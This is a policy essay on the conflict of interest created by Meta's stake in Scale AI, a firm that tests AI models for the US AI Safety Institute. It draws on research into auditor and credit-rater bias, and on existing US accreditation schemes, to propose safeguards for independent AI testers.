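The loss of trust mattered more to the testing channel than the lost revenue. A developer that won't send Scale its training data because of Meta is unlikely to send it an unreleased model. If the reports about Google, Microsoft and xAI were right, then within days three of the largest developers had become unlikely to use the channel, before the first test existed. Their departure also made Scale less dependent on Meta's rivals and probably more dependent on Meta.

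### What the regulators and the institute did

The deal did not need approval from US antitrust authorities because Meta was not buying control, according to Godoy. They could still investigate whether it harmed competition or was a way to avoid review. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, thought Meta had been smart to take a nonvoting minority stake. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for scrutiny, and the Federal Trade Commission declined to comment.

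Even a full antitrust review would have covered only competition, such as whether Meta could cut its rivals off from training data. It was up to the institute to decide whether Scale could still test Meta's models fairly.

The institute's partnership with Scale continued after the purchase and produced DualChem more than 16 months later. The institute's news list shows no review, suspension or renewed approval, but the institute could have reviewed Scale without announcing it.

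Lutnick had given the institute a new name and mission that month, which made a careful review less likely. The law on CRADAs, which covers only government employees' conflicts of interest, also did not require the institute to look at Scale's new owner, though a clause in the agreement itself might have. The most direct way to find out what the institute did would be to request its correspondence with Scale from June 2025 onward under the Freedom of Information Act. Until someone obtains those records, an official who uses DualChem's scores can't tell whether the institute judged Meta's stake harmless, set conditions or never considered it.

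### Scale at the end of 2026

Meta's 49% stake and the $29 billion valuation are still the latest confirmed figures, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026). Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, replaced Droege as chief executive on 10 August 2026. Paul Vogel will take over from Cinelli as finance chief on 11 January 2027.

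Wang's position at Scale now looks stronger than the one Lennon and Levinson described. They called him a member of the board who, like any outside director, would stay out of daily management. Scale AI's (2026) announcement of deSouza's appointment called Wang chairman of the board and quoted him saying there was "no better person" for the job. Appointing a chief executive is not daily management, so Scale has not broken its promise, but the person responsible for Meta's models now chairs the board that chooses the chief executive of the company testing them.

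Scale's business is changing too. By about the start of 2028, it expects to earn more from building AI applications than from selling data, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). That would make it less dependent on developers' fees, but it would also create a new conflict of interest, because Scale builds its applications on other companies' models. It would increasingly use the models it tests, so it would not strictly be a third party. If it had built a hospital's software on one model, a bad safety score for that model would be awkward for Scale and its client.

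Estrada names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of War as customers. Meta is the only leading AI developer among them. It has also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, and the definition of a third party would not rule out Scale.

### How a review should work

Private testers should have to notify the government of any large change in their ties to developers. The rule must count a developer's share of the profits as well as its votes, because a rule based on votes alone would have missed Meta's purchase. A reasonable threshold might be 10% of either. Notice should also be required when a developer's executive joins or chairs the tester's board, or when a contract with a developer brings in more than 15% of the tester's revenue. The tester should give notice in confidence before it signs. News of Meta's deal leaked a few days before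 the announcement, so the institute may have learned of it from the press.

Limits should apply from the day of the notice, because the review will take weeks and a leak cannot be undone. In June 2025, the institute could have barred Scale from accepting any unreleased model under the agreement unless its developer knew about Meta's stake and consented in writing. It could also have cut off departing employees' access to the secret questions. Scale could have kept writing new questions, and any scores it published during the review would have carried a note about Meta's stake.

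The institute would then repeat its conflict check using documents rather than assurances. It would need the shareholder agreement, the size and length of Meta's contract, the rules for Wang's recusal and a record of when the board applied them. It should also ask whether SEAL's staff own shares in Scale and who can overrule the lab's decision to publish a score. An agency with a small budget can do this in a month or two, since most of the answers are in a few contracts.

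If a tester is barred from examining its new owner's models, a developer that feared a particular tester could escape its tests by buying a stake in it. The government can prevent this if it holds a full copy of each test and may run it on the owner's models or give it to another firm to run.

The review should end with a published decision to continue, continue with conditions, suspend or stop, along with the reasons. The government can explain how it weighed the owner's stake without revealing trade secrets. A sensible decision would have been to let Scale keep writing questions while the institute or another firm ran the tests that compared Meta with its rivals. That condition would have been easy to impose in June 2025, because Scale had not yet published any tests under the agreement.

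## Choosing safeguards: what studies of paid auditors and raters found

Nobody has measured whether Scale's ties to developers changed its scores, so Scale's record can't show which conditions the institute should have set. Researchers have measured such effects among pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and people who give advice. Their results strongly support a package of reforms in which a neutral body assigns and pays the testers and has someone else repeat part of their work. The evidence for relying on disclosure is much weaker, and there is almost none for recusal.

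### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily must have a private firm audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports.

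Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800.
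- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules and found that false reporting by auditors was widespread. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors put 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the colleges put 59% over it. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

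The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the change. This suggests that the institute might achieve less by replacing Scale with a more reputable company on the same terms than by changing the terms.

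Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) at plants under the new rules. That average depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for readings many times over the limit.

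It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money. Checks alone do little if the plant still picks the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

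There is some suggestive evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus made reports more honest. But the bonus began at all these plants at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately on plants under the old rules after the colleges had rechecked their work.

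A government that copied only one part of the package could not count on an 80% improvement. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but say these numbers are far from definitive.

### When the rated companies began to pay

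A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't easily explain why S&P caught up, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

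S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment caused the increase.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. A company that pays an agency may share more private information with it, and there is evidence that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. The evidence that payment changed the ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from one agency's change of fees half a century ago.

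Once both agencies charged issuers, their ratings agreed, so an investor comparing them in 1976 would have seen no sign of a problem. Two AI testers that depend on the same developers could agree just as closely and both be too lenient. If the institute wants a second opinion on Scale's scores, it should ask a tester with different customers.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings favored the interests of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A government agency that had already bought a model might likewise prefer not to hear that it was unsafe. A central fund for AI testing should therefore be controlled by someone with no stake in the results.

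### When the rater's owners had a stake in the result

Moody's is the closest studied parallel to Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale. Moody's became a listed company in October 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. They also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of the most important of these companies more favorably than rival agencies S&P or Fitch did.

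An earlier version of the study, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou's *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), covers 9,550 new bonds, including 927 from companies in which Berkshire or Davis had a large holding. Compared with S&P, Moody's rated those 927 about 0.47 notches higher than it rated other bonds. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale. On a bond of average size, a 0.47-notch difference would save the issuer about $400,000 a year in interest. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's was also 71 days slower for companies tied to its owners.

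Before it was listed, Moody's gave no such advantage to companies in which Berkshire and Davis had large holdings. This makes it less likely that Berkshire had simply invested in strong companies that deserved better ratings. The higher ratings were also not associated with a lower expected risk of default, though they should have been if Moody's had known something that S&P did not.

The advantage was larger for Berkshire's companies (0.59 notches) than for Davis's (0.45), and Berkshire owned more of Moody's, an average of 16.4% compared with Davis's 6.9%. The researchers found no significant advantage for companies tied to large shareholders who did not keep their stakes for long.

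Rating agencies' owners were not randomly assigned, so other explanations remain possible. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), the same researchers found that Moody's became more generous to issuers in general after it went public. The before-and-after comparison may partly reflect that wider change. This objection applies less to the comparison with other companies' bonds in the same years.

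Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received if Moody's had not been listed, and also found a lasting increase in their ratings. Kedia and colleagues found only weak signs that S&P favored companies tied to its parent's owners, and the parent had a stable large shareholder for only three quarters.

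Meta has a more direct interest than Berkshire had, because it makes some of the models that Scale might test. Its share of Scale is also twice what Berkshire and Davis together held in Moody's. But Meta's shares carry no votes, while Berkshire and Davis held common stock, which normally does. The study can't separate the influence of votes from that of money, so it doesn't show how much Meta's lack of votes helps. We also can't use a half-notch difference in bond ratings to estimate how many points a chemistry test score might shift.

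When the bank Security Pacific wanted to buy the rating agency Duff and Phelps in 1984, the Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings after the purchase, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers. Under the same rule, Scale would have had to stop publishing scores in June 2025.

The European Union later considered barring an agency from rating the securities of any shareholder who owned 10% or more of the agency, and barring investors from buying more than 5% of an agency. A 10% threshold would have missed Davis, even though his companies seem to have benefited. The study did not test for favoritism toward smaller shareholders, so it does not show whether 5% would be low enough. It also did not test whether a limit would have removed the bias.

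### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, but in some experiments it has made matters worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a study in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar after getting advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details.

The participants were 147 students. Those who guessed saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of these conflicted conditions a note with the advice disclosed this incentive.

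The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Advisers also wrote down their own estimate of each jar's value. Those with a conflict suggested $3.32 more than their own estimate when the conflict was hidden and over $7 more when it was disclosed.

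The people who received the advice did not discount it enough to make up for this. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they earned less when they knew about the conflict, while their advisers earned more. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. A warning can also make misleading someone feel more acceptable. The researchers got similar results with house prices instead of coins.

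Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers could earn a prize by persuading people to choose the worse of two gambles. Among people who got the bad advice, the share who followed it rose from 52% when advisers hid the prize to 81% when they disclosed it, even though disclosure made people trust the advice less. Refusing would have seemed like calling the adviser corrupt. People felt much less pressure to follow the advice when an outside source revealed the conflict privately. An official who works with Scale might feel similar pressure, which is a reason for the institute to report Scale's ties itself.

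Later studies found conditions in which disclosure works better. Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment and found that disclosure helped people when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, but could hurt them when the conflicted adviser had given good advice. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped only when people saw both pieces of advice at once and knew which came from the conflicted adviser, and when the bias was obvious.

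Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews research on laws that publicize drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of branded and generic drugs. A federal law from 2012 had little effect on average payments, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

The coin-jar experiment probably overstates the danger for AI testing. The advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to lose, and the people they advised had no way to check their claims. Scale works under its own name and has future business to protect, and the institute can repeat Scale's tests if it has the questions. Disclosure is more useful to an institute that can check the scores than to a procurement official who can only guess how much to discount them.

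### Matching safeguards to the evidence

| Safeguard | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat testing | Duflo and colleagues | Strong as part of a package, with tentative signs that it helps by itself |
| Assignment by a neutral body | Duflo and colleagues | Strong as part of a package, unknown by itself |
| Pooled payment | Duflo and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | Strong as part of a package, with moderate evidence that the payer affects ratings |
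| Ownership limits | Kedia and colleagues | Moderate evidence of the problem, none on the remedy |
| Disclosure | Cain and colleagues; Robertson | Weak by itself, better alongside an unbiased second opinion |
| Recusal | Kedia and colleagues, indirectly | Very weak |

None of these studies compared raters who used recusal with raters who did not, but the Moody's case gives some reason to doubt that recusal would prevent bias. Moody's said it kept its analysts separate from its business side, yet its ratings still seem to have favored its owners' companies. The owners' large holdings were public, so analysts could have known about them without hearing from anyone at Berkshire. Scale's graders would likewise still know who owns the company if its directors were recused.

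Hiding the models' names from graders would address that problem more directly. Robertson lists blinding experts among the policies likely to help, along with second opinions and pay for performance. Blinding costs almost nothing on a test with written answers, although an experienced grader may recognize a model's style.

### How well the findings transfer to AI testing

AI tests are largely automated, which leaves less room for the kind of false reporting seen in Gujarat. Automation also makes repeat testing cheaper, since nobody has to visit a factory. Suppose the institute had chemists regrade a random 20% of a model's answers to DualChem's 600 questions. If Scale's graders had scored 12 answers too generously, the sample of 120 would include two or three of them on average, with about a 7% chance of missing all 12. Doing this for 30 models would mean regrading 3,600 answers, which would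 take 300 hours at five minutes each.

Honest graders make mistakes too, so the institute would have to check whether generous mistakes were more common for Scale's customers than for other developers. Regrading would also leave the choice of questions unchecked. This problem did not arise in Gujarat, where the rules specified which pollutants to measure.

The small number of testers is a more serious obstacle, especially for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only five companies could test a model's knowledge of chemistry, two might sell training data to its developer and a rival might partly own a third. The developer would then know that one of the remaining two would test its next model, and could try to win favor with both. Even so, a neutral choice between the two would keep the developer from firing a tester over a bad score.

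A small market might also make testers more careful, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues agree that this can help but argue, citing recent American history, that it is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI testers, who may need weeks to set up secure access to an unreleased model.

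An AI tester's errors are also harder to detect. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat a pollution reading at the same place with the same method, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The studies of rating agencies faced a similar problem, since nobody knows a bond's true risk when an agency rates it. The researchers instead compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and checked whether the gap was different for companies with ties to one agency.

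The institute could compare Scale's scores with another firm's in the same way. But Scale might test only two or three of Meta's models, whereas the Moody's study had 927 bonds from companies tied to Moody's owners. The comparison could reveal a large bias but probably not one of two points.

Finally, accurate scores may not make developers change their models. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and emissions fell mainly at the plants most likely to face such penalties. The institute has no comparable power. Better testing would still give officials more accurate information, but developers would have little reason to respond unless a bad score could have consequences, such as the loss of a government contract.

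## Setting up an accreditation: existing US schemes and the proposals of 2026

The reforms that worked in Gujarat needed a body that could choose the auditors, check their work and drop the bad ones. Accreditation bodies do much of this for testing laboratories, and NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields. The institute could ask another NIST office to accredit AI testers, though this would take far more work than signing a research agreement with one company.

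### Eight steps from scope to withdrawal

NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). The general procedure, in a handbook from NIST (2020), has roughly eight steps:

1. Define the scope. NVLAP accredits a laboratory for particular tests, not for testing in general. An agency or company that wants a new program sends a written request, naming the tests and estimating how many laboratories would apply and who would use their results.
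2. Publish the criteria. NVLAP develops them with outside experts, for example at workshops open to anyone interested, and puts the final version online.
3. Take applications. A laboratory of any size may apply. It must say who owns it, supply an organizational chart and pay a fee.
4. Assess competence and impartiality. Assessors read the laboratory's procedures and records, then usually visit for one to five days to inspect equipment, interview staff and watch tests. The laboratory can object to an assessor who has a conflict of interest.
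5. Test proficiency. In most fields, the laboratory tests an item whose properties the examiners already know, or one that other laboratories also test, so that NVLAP can compare the results.
6. Grant the accreditation. The head of NVLAP decides, not the assessors who made the visit, and only after the laboratory has corrected every fault. The certificate has an expiry date and comes with a list of the approved tests.
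7. Watch the laboratory. Assessors return during the first year and every two years after that. Anyone can file a complaint.
8. Suspend or withdraw. NVLAP publishes the names of laboratories that have lost their status, with the dates and the tests affected.

NVLAP settles the criteria before it considers any applicant, which makes it harder to write them to suit a favorite. The laboratories' fees cover the program's costs, so the institute would not have to fund an AI program from its budget of $10 million a year, although small testers might struggle to pay the fees.

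Laboratories must meet the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers matters such as impartiality, confidentiality, staff, equipment, the choice of methods, measurement uncertainty and complaints. Accreditors can be careless or biased too, so they must meet another international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. NIST's rules require both standards, and a Federal Register notice (2020) updated the rules to the 2017 versions.

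Common standards also let countries accept one another's laboratories. NVLAP belongs to an international arrangement whose members recognize laboratories accredited by other members. No comparable arrangement supported Scale's 2025 offer of one test for several countries' institutes.

NVLAP also limits laboratories' use of its name and symbol to announcements of their accreditation and reports of tests that the accreditation covers. Laboratories that break these rules can lose their accreditation. Scale's phrase "AISI-approved" would probably have broken a similar rule.

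NIST carries out these assessments under section 3710a, the law that also governs CRADAs. It probably doesn't need a new law to accredit AI testers, because NVLAP can set up a program at the written request of a government agency or a private organization. The AI Safety Institute could send that request.

### Cryptographic modules: private laboratories test and the government validates

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data. The US and Canadian governments have a joint program to validate these modules, and they accept the ones that pass for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. This gives manufacturers a good reason to have their modules tested.

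In this scheme, NVLAP accredits private laboratories, which test the modules. The validation program, run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, then reviews the laboratories' reports and decides whether to validate the modules. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a laboratory has to do.

In the entry exam, laboratory staff answer questions about the standards and about how they would test a particular design. The laboratory also receives a module built to break the standard in one or more ways, and must find and document the faults and name the requirements the module fails. For this kind of testing, NIST schedules the first assessment only after the laboratory has passed that exercise. The laboratory must also have at least two certified testers at all times and submit at least two reports a year, which keeps its staff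 in practice.

The government keeps checking accredited laboratories by treating every report they submit as another proficiency test. It can suspend a laboratory that submits seriously flawed reports or loses key technical staff without replacing them. About ten Scale employees left with Wang in June 2025. Under this rule, their departure could have led to an inspection if any of them were key testers.

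A manufacturer can still pay for a private report and keep bad results to itself, but it can't get its module validated that way. Under Scale's 2025 plan, by contrast, a developer could hide a bad score and lose nothing, because no government decision depended on the result. Accreditation would have changed that only if someone, such as a federal agency buying AI, also required the test.

Scale would have difficulty meeting the conflict-of-interest rules. A third-party laboratory may have no financial interest in its testing work beyond its fees. It also may not test a module if its staff designed or built any part of the module, wrote original documentation for it or had an ownership interest in it. If training data counts as part of a model, Scale could not test any model trained on its data. Scale could argue that supplying examples is not building the model, but its workers' answers and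 preferences shape the finished model much more than an ordinary supplier's goods shape a product.

The rules on ownership, however, are lenient. A company may own the laboratory that tests its module, as long as the laboratory is organizationally independent. Such a laboratory is classed as first-party. This makes more sense for encryption than for AI, because cryptographic laboratories use testing tools that the validation program supplies, apply detailed published requirements, and send their reports to government reviewers. A chemist who grades a model's written answer has much more discretion, so it matters more who employs the chemist.

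According to NIST's *Testing Laboratories*, a laboratory must be accredited and sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST to join the scheme. Scale has a CRADA but no accreditation, so its agreement resembles one requirement of a scheme that does not yet exist for AI.

### Electrical products: OSHA's rule on owners

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, requires employers to use certified versions of many products, most of them electrical. Private firms called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories test and certify these products.

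OSHA's rules once required or implied that only two organizations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, could test and certify workplace products. Other laboratories said they were losing money as a result, according to OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999). In 1988 OSHA opened the work to any organization that met its published requirements. Naming one AI evaluator before writing the criteria risks the same problem, because the favored firm gains customers and experience while its competitors wait.

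OSHA inspects applicant laboratories, publishes its preliminary finding and takes public comments before it decides. Its approval, which it calls recognition, lasts five years. According to OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), recognition "is not a delegation or grant of government authority". Even a recognized laboratory does not test on OSHA's behalf, whereas FedScoop reported that Scale would test on behalf of the institute.

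The regulation, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests. From 1999 to 2019, OSHA interpreted this with a list of warning signs. If any of them applied, it presumed that the laboratory was under pressure that could affect its results:

- The laboratory was organizationally affiliated with a manufacturer, vendor or major user of the products.
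- One of these companies, or a major owner of one, held more than 2% of the laboratory.
- The laboratory received significant financing from any of them.
- Someone in a substantial position at the laboratory was also a director or key employee of such a company, or had a significant financial interest in it.

Meta's 49% stake is more than 24 times the ownership limit. The rule, as OSHA quoted it, applied to ownership and made no exception for non-voting shares. Wang would trigger the presumption even without that stake, because he chairs Scale's board and leads AI development at Meta. Meta's $14.3 billion might also count as significant financing, though much of it seems to have gone to Scale's owners rather than to the company.

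A laboratory could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence" that any pressure was minor or absent. If it failed, OSHA could still recognize it with conditions, such as limits on whose products it could test.

OSHA applied the rule to Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory that the testing group Bureau Veritas bought in May 2005. The French investment company Wendel owned a majority of Bureau Veritas and was also a major owner of Legrand, which makes electrical products.

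Curtis-Straus offered much the same defenses that Scale later offered its customers. It described firewalls, outside auditors and a compliance committee, and said that Wendel did not manage its daily work. It also saw "no reason to believe" that directors would start an international conspiracy to compromise it. OSHA was not persuaded. A majority owner can replace a company's leaders, change its policies or sell it, even if it stays out of daily work.

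Wendel gradually reduced its stake in Legrand from 32% to nothing, but OSHA still found a conflict because Wendel by then had stakes in other companies whose products might need certification, including 98% of a maker of industrial bakery equipment. In April 2014 OSHA renewed the laboratory's recognition with conditions.

Scale would have a better argument about control than Curtis-Straus did. Meta's shares have no votes and make up less than half of the company, so OSHA's reasoning about majority owners does not directly apply. But the 2% presumption did not depend on control, and Meta is itself a developer, whereas Wendel only invested in manufacturers.

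OSHA considered conditions appropriate only if it could check that the laboratory was following them, a test that would be useful for any AI scheme. The government could easily check a ban on testing Meta's models by looking at which models Scale had tested, but it could not check whether graders had followed an instruction to ignore who owns Scale. OSHA had also asked Curtis-Straus how it would guarantee that it would not test products made by Legrand or Legrand's competitors. Applied to Meta and its competitors, the same restriction would bar Scale from testing nearly all the most capable models.

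The case also shows that a careful process can be slow. OSHA first wrote to Curtis-Straus about the problem almost two years after the purchase, and made its final decision seven years after that. The laboratory kept its recognition throughout because it had applied for renewal on time. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time, so an AI scheme would need deadlines and limits on what a tester may do during a review.

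OSHA has since dropped the automatic presumption. In *Directive Transition Memo*, Jillings (2019) announced a new policy that focuses on whether a laboratory can identify, eliminate and control risks to its impartiality. OSHA's 2016 draft of that policy had no percentage limit, and laboratories would have to control any remaining risk well enough that a reasonable person would still have confidence in them.

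Under this newer approach, Meta's 49% stake would not automatically count against Scale, but Scale would have to list it as a risk and show how it controlled that risk. The separation of operations that Scale promised customers in 2025 would help, but Scale would also need safeguards against favoritism, such as hiding models' names from graders. The new approach suits complicated corporate groups better than a fixed limit does, but it requires more judgment from the regulator. OSHA admitted under the old rule that it could not analyze laboratories' owners in depth. A small AI institute would have the same difficulty, so the 2% presumption may be the better model for it.

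OSHA's program also requires laboratories to inspect the factories that make certified products, since later units may differ from the sample they tested. The 2016 draft set a minimum of two visits a year, or four where the risk was higher. AI developers often change a model after releasing it, so an accredited tester should likewise repeat at least part of its test on the updated version.

### The Scale agreement against the same steps

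This table compares NVLAP's steps with the public record on Scale's agreement. "Not met" means the step has to happen in public and apparently did not. "Not public" means the institute could have done the step privately.

| Step | Public record on Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | Scale named possible subjects, but the research plan is unpublished | Not public |
| Publish criteria | None published | Not met |
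| Take applications | No known open call; the idea came out of Scale's contacts with the institute | Not met |
| Assess competence | Scale listed its earlier tests; no account of a government assessment | Not public |
| Assess impartiality | No account of a check, either before signing or after Meta's purchase | Not public |
| Test proficiency | No known exam | Not public |
| Grant | No government certificate, list of approved tests or expiry date | Not met |
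| Watch | Government experts advised on DualChem; no known inspections | Not public |
| Suspend or withdraw | No published grounds or procedure | Not met |
| Sign a CRADA, as cryptographic laboratories must | FedScoop identified the agreement as a CRADA | Met |

The five results marked "not public" could turn out in Scale's favor. The institute employed people who knew how to test models, and they may have looked closely at Scale's work before signing. But a procurement official can't use an unpublished assessment to decide how far to trust a score.

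Scale signed a research agreement and never claimed to be accredited, and most research partners would do just as badly in this table. OpenMined, for example, would have no reason to pass a proficiency exam. The comparison is fair to Scale only because it also advertised a testing service for developers, used the institute's name to promote it and called the tests approved. Scale should therefore expect customers to ask who checked the service.

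### Whether it is too early for fixed criteria

A better objection is that nobody yet knows what an accredited AI tester should have to do. Cryptographic laboratories apply a settled standard, so two competent ones should reach the same verdict on a module, but AI testing has no such standard. Evaluations that measure what they are supposed to are still "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and there is little agreement on what the main risks are.

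Criteria written too early could do harm. If the government had fixed a list of approved benchmarks in 2024, accredited testers might still be running them long after the best models began scoring near the maximum. Firms with better methods would have to wait for the list to change. Official approval could also make a weak test look reliable. Even in cryptography, Moore and colleagues warn that accreditation is a finding of competence and does not guarantee a laboratory's performance.

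This is a good reason to leave the methods open, but it doesn't apply to most of the criteria for impartiality. Even before the science of chemistry benchmarks is settled, the government can require a tester to disclose its owners, keep records of every run, protect unreleased models and decline to test models it helped to train. Those rules could take effect at once, and NVLAP can change a program's tests later without starting over.

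Proficiency exams could also work before methods settle, because they check whether testers find known faults, whatever method they use. Suppose NIST hid ten faults in a model and passed any tester that found at least seven. One fault might be a way of phrasing requests that makes the model ignore its safeguards. If the chances of finding each fault are independent, a good tester that finds 80% of such faults on average would pass about 88% of the time, and a poor tester that finds half would pass about 17% of the time. Requiring two exams with different faults would reduce the poor tester's chance of passing to 3%, but it would also reduce the good tester's to 77%, so testers that fail should be able to try again.

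Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a firm could train its staff for the exam. The exam would still be better evidence than a list of the firm's past publications. The government could begin with a provisional accreditation in one subject, such as chemistry, that expires after a year to limit the damage from bad criteria.

### Proposals for choosing and supervising AI testers

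The proposal closest to a full accreditation scheme is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The proposal therefore combines accreditation with two of the reforms from Gujarat, neutral assignment and pooled payment.

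Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The White House's growing influence over the institute supports their concern, but their clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight and could face the same pressure. Congress would have to protect the clearinghouse's decisions on accreditation and assignment from political interference.

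The clearinghouse is meant to prevent conflicts of interest between developers and auditors. If it knew about Meta's stake, it could send Meta's models to an auditor other than Scale. But random assignment might give Scale a model from Google or OpenAI, which compete with Meta, so the clearinghouse would need a rule against that too. It would also need to know which developers buy Scale's data. Pooling the audit fees would not remove the conflict those sales create, because the data contracts are worth far more than the audits are likely to be.

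A second proposal would avoid commercial testers for some of the most sensitive work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, as assessors under President Trump's June 2026 order on testing models' hacking abilities. The agreements that fund these centers restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on developers' money. Scale would be unlikely to qualify because of its data business and its part-owner.

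Liu also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The cryptographic scheme avoids much of this problem by having one body test and another validate. Research centers that depend on the Department of Defense would not have Scale's conflicts, but they may hesitate to criticize an agency they work with.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes another approach, in which states license private "independent verification organizations". A developer would choose a licensed organization to check its systems and get some legal protection in return. California's Senate Bill 813, a 2025 forerunner, would have let the state's attorney general revoke an organization's status if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry. Meta's purchase would have been an obvious case for using that power. If a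 tester was already selling data to developers when it applied, the state would have to deal with that separate problem before granting the license.

The main weakness of this model is that developers choose their verifier, as plants chose their auditors in Gujarat. The state would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests and take away licenses often enough for the threat to be credible.

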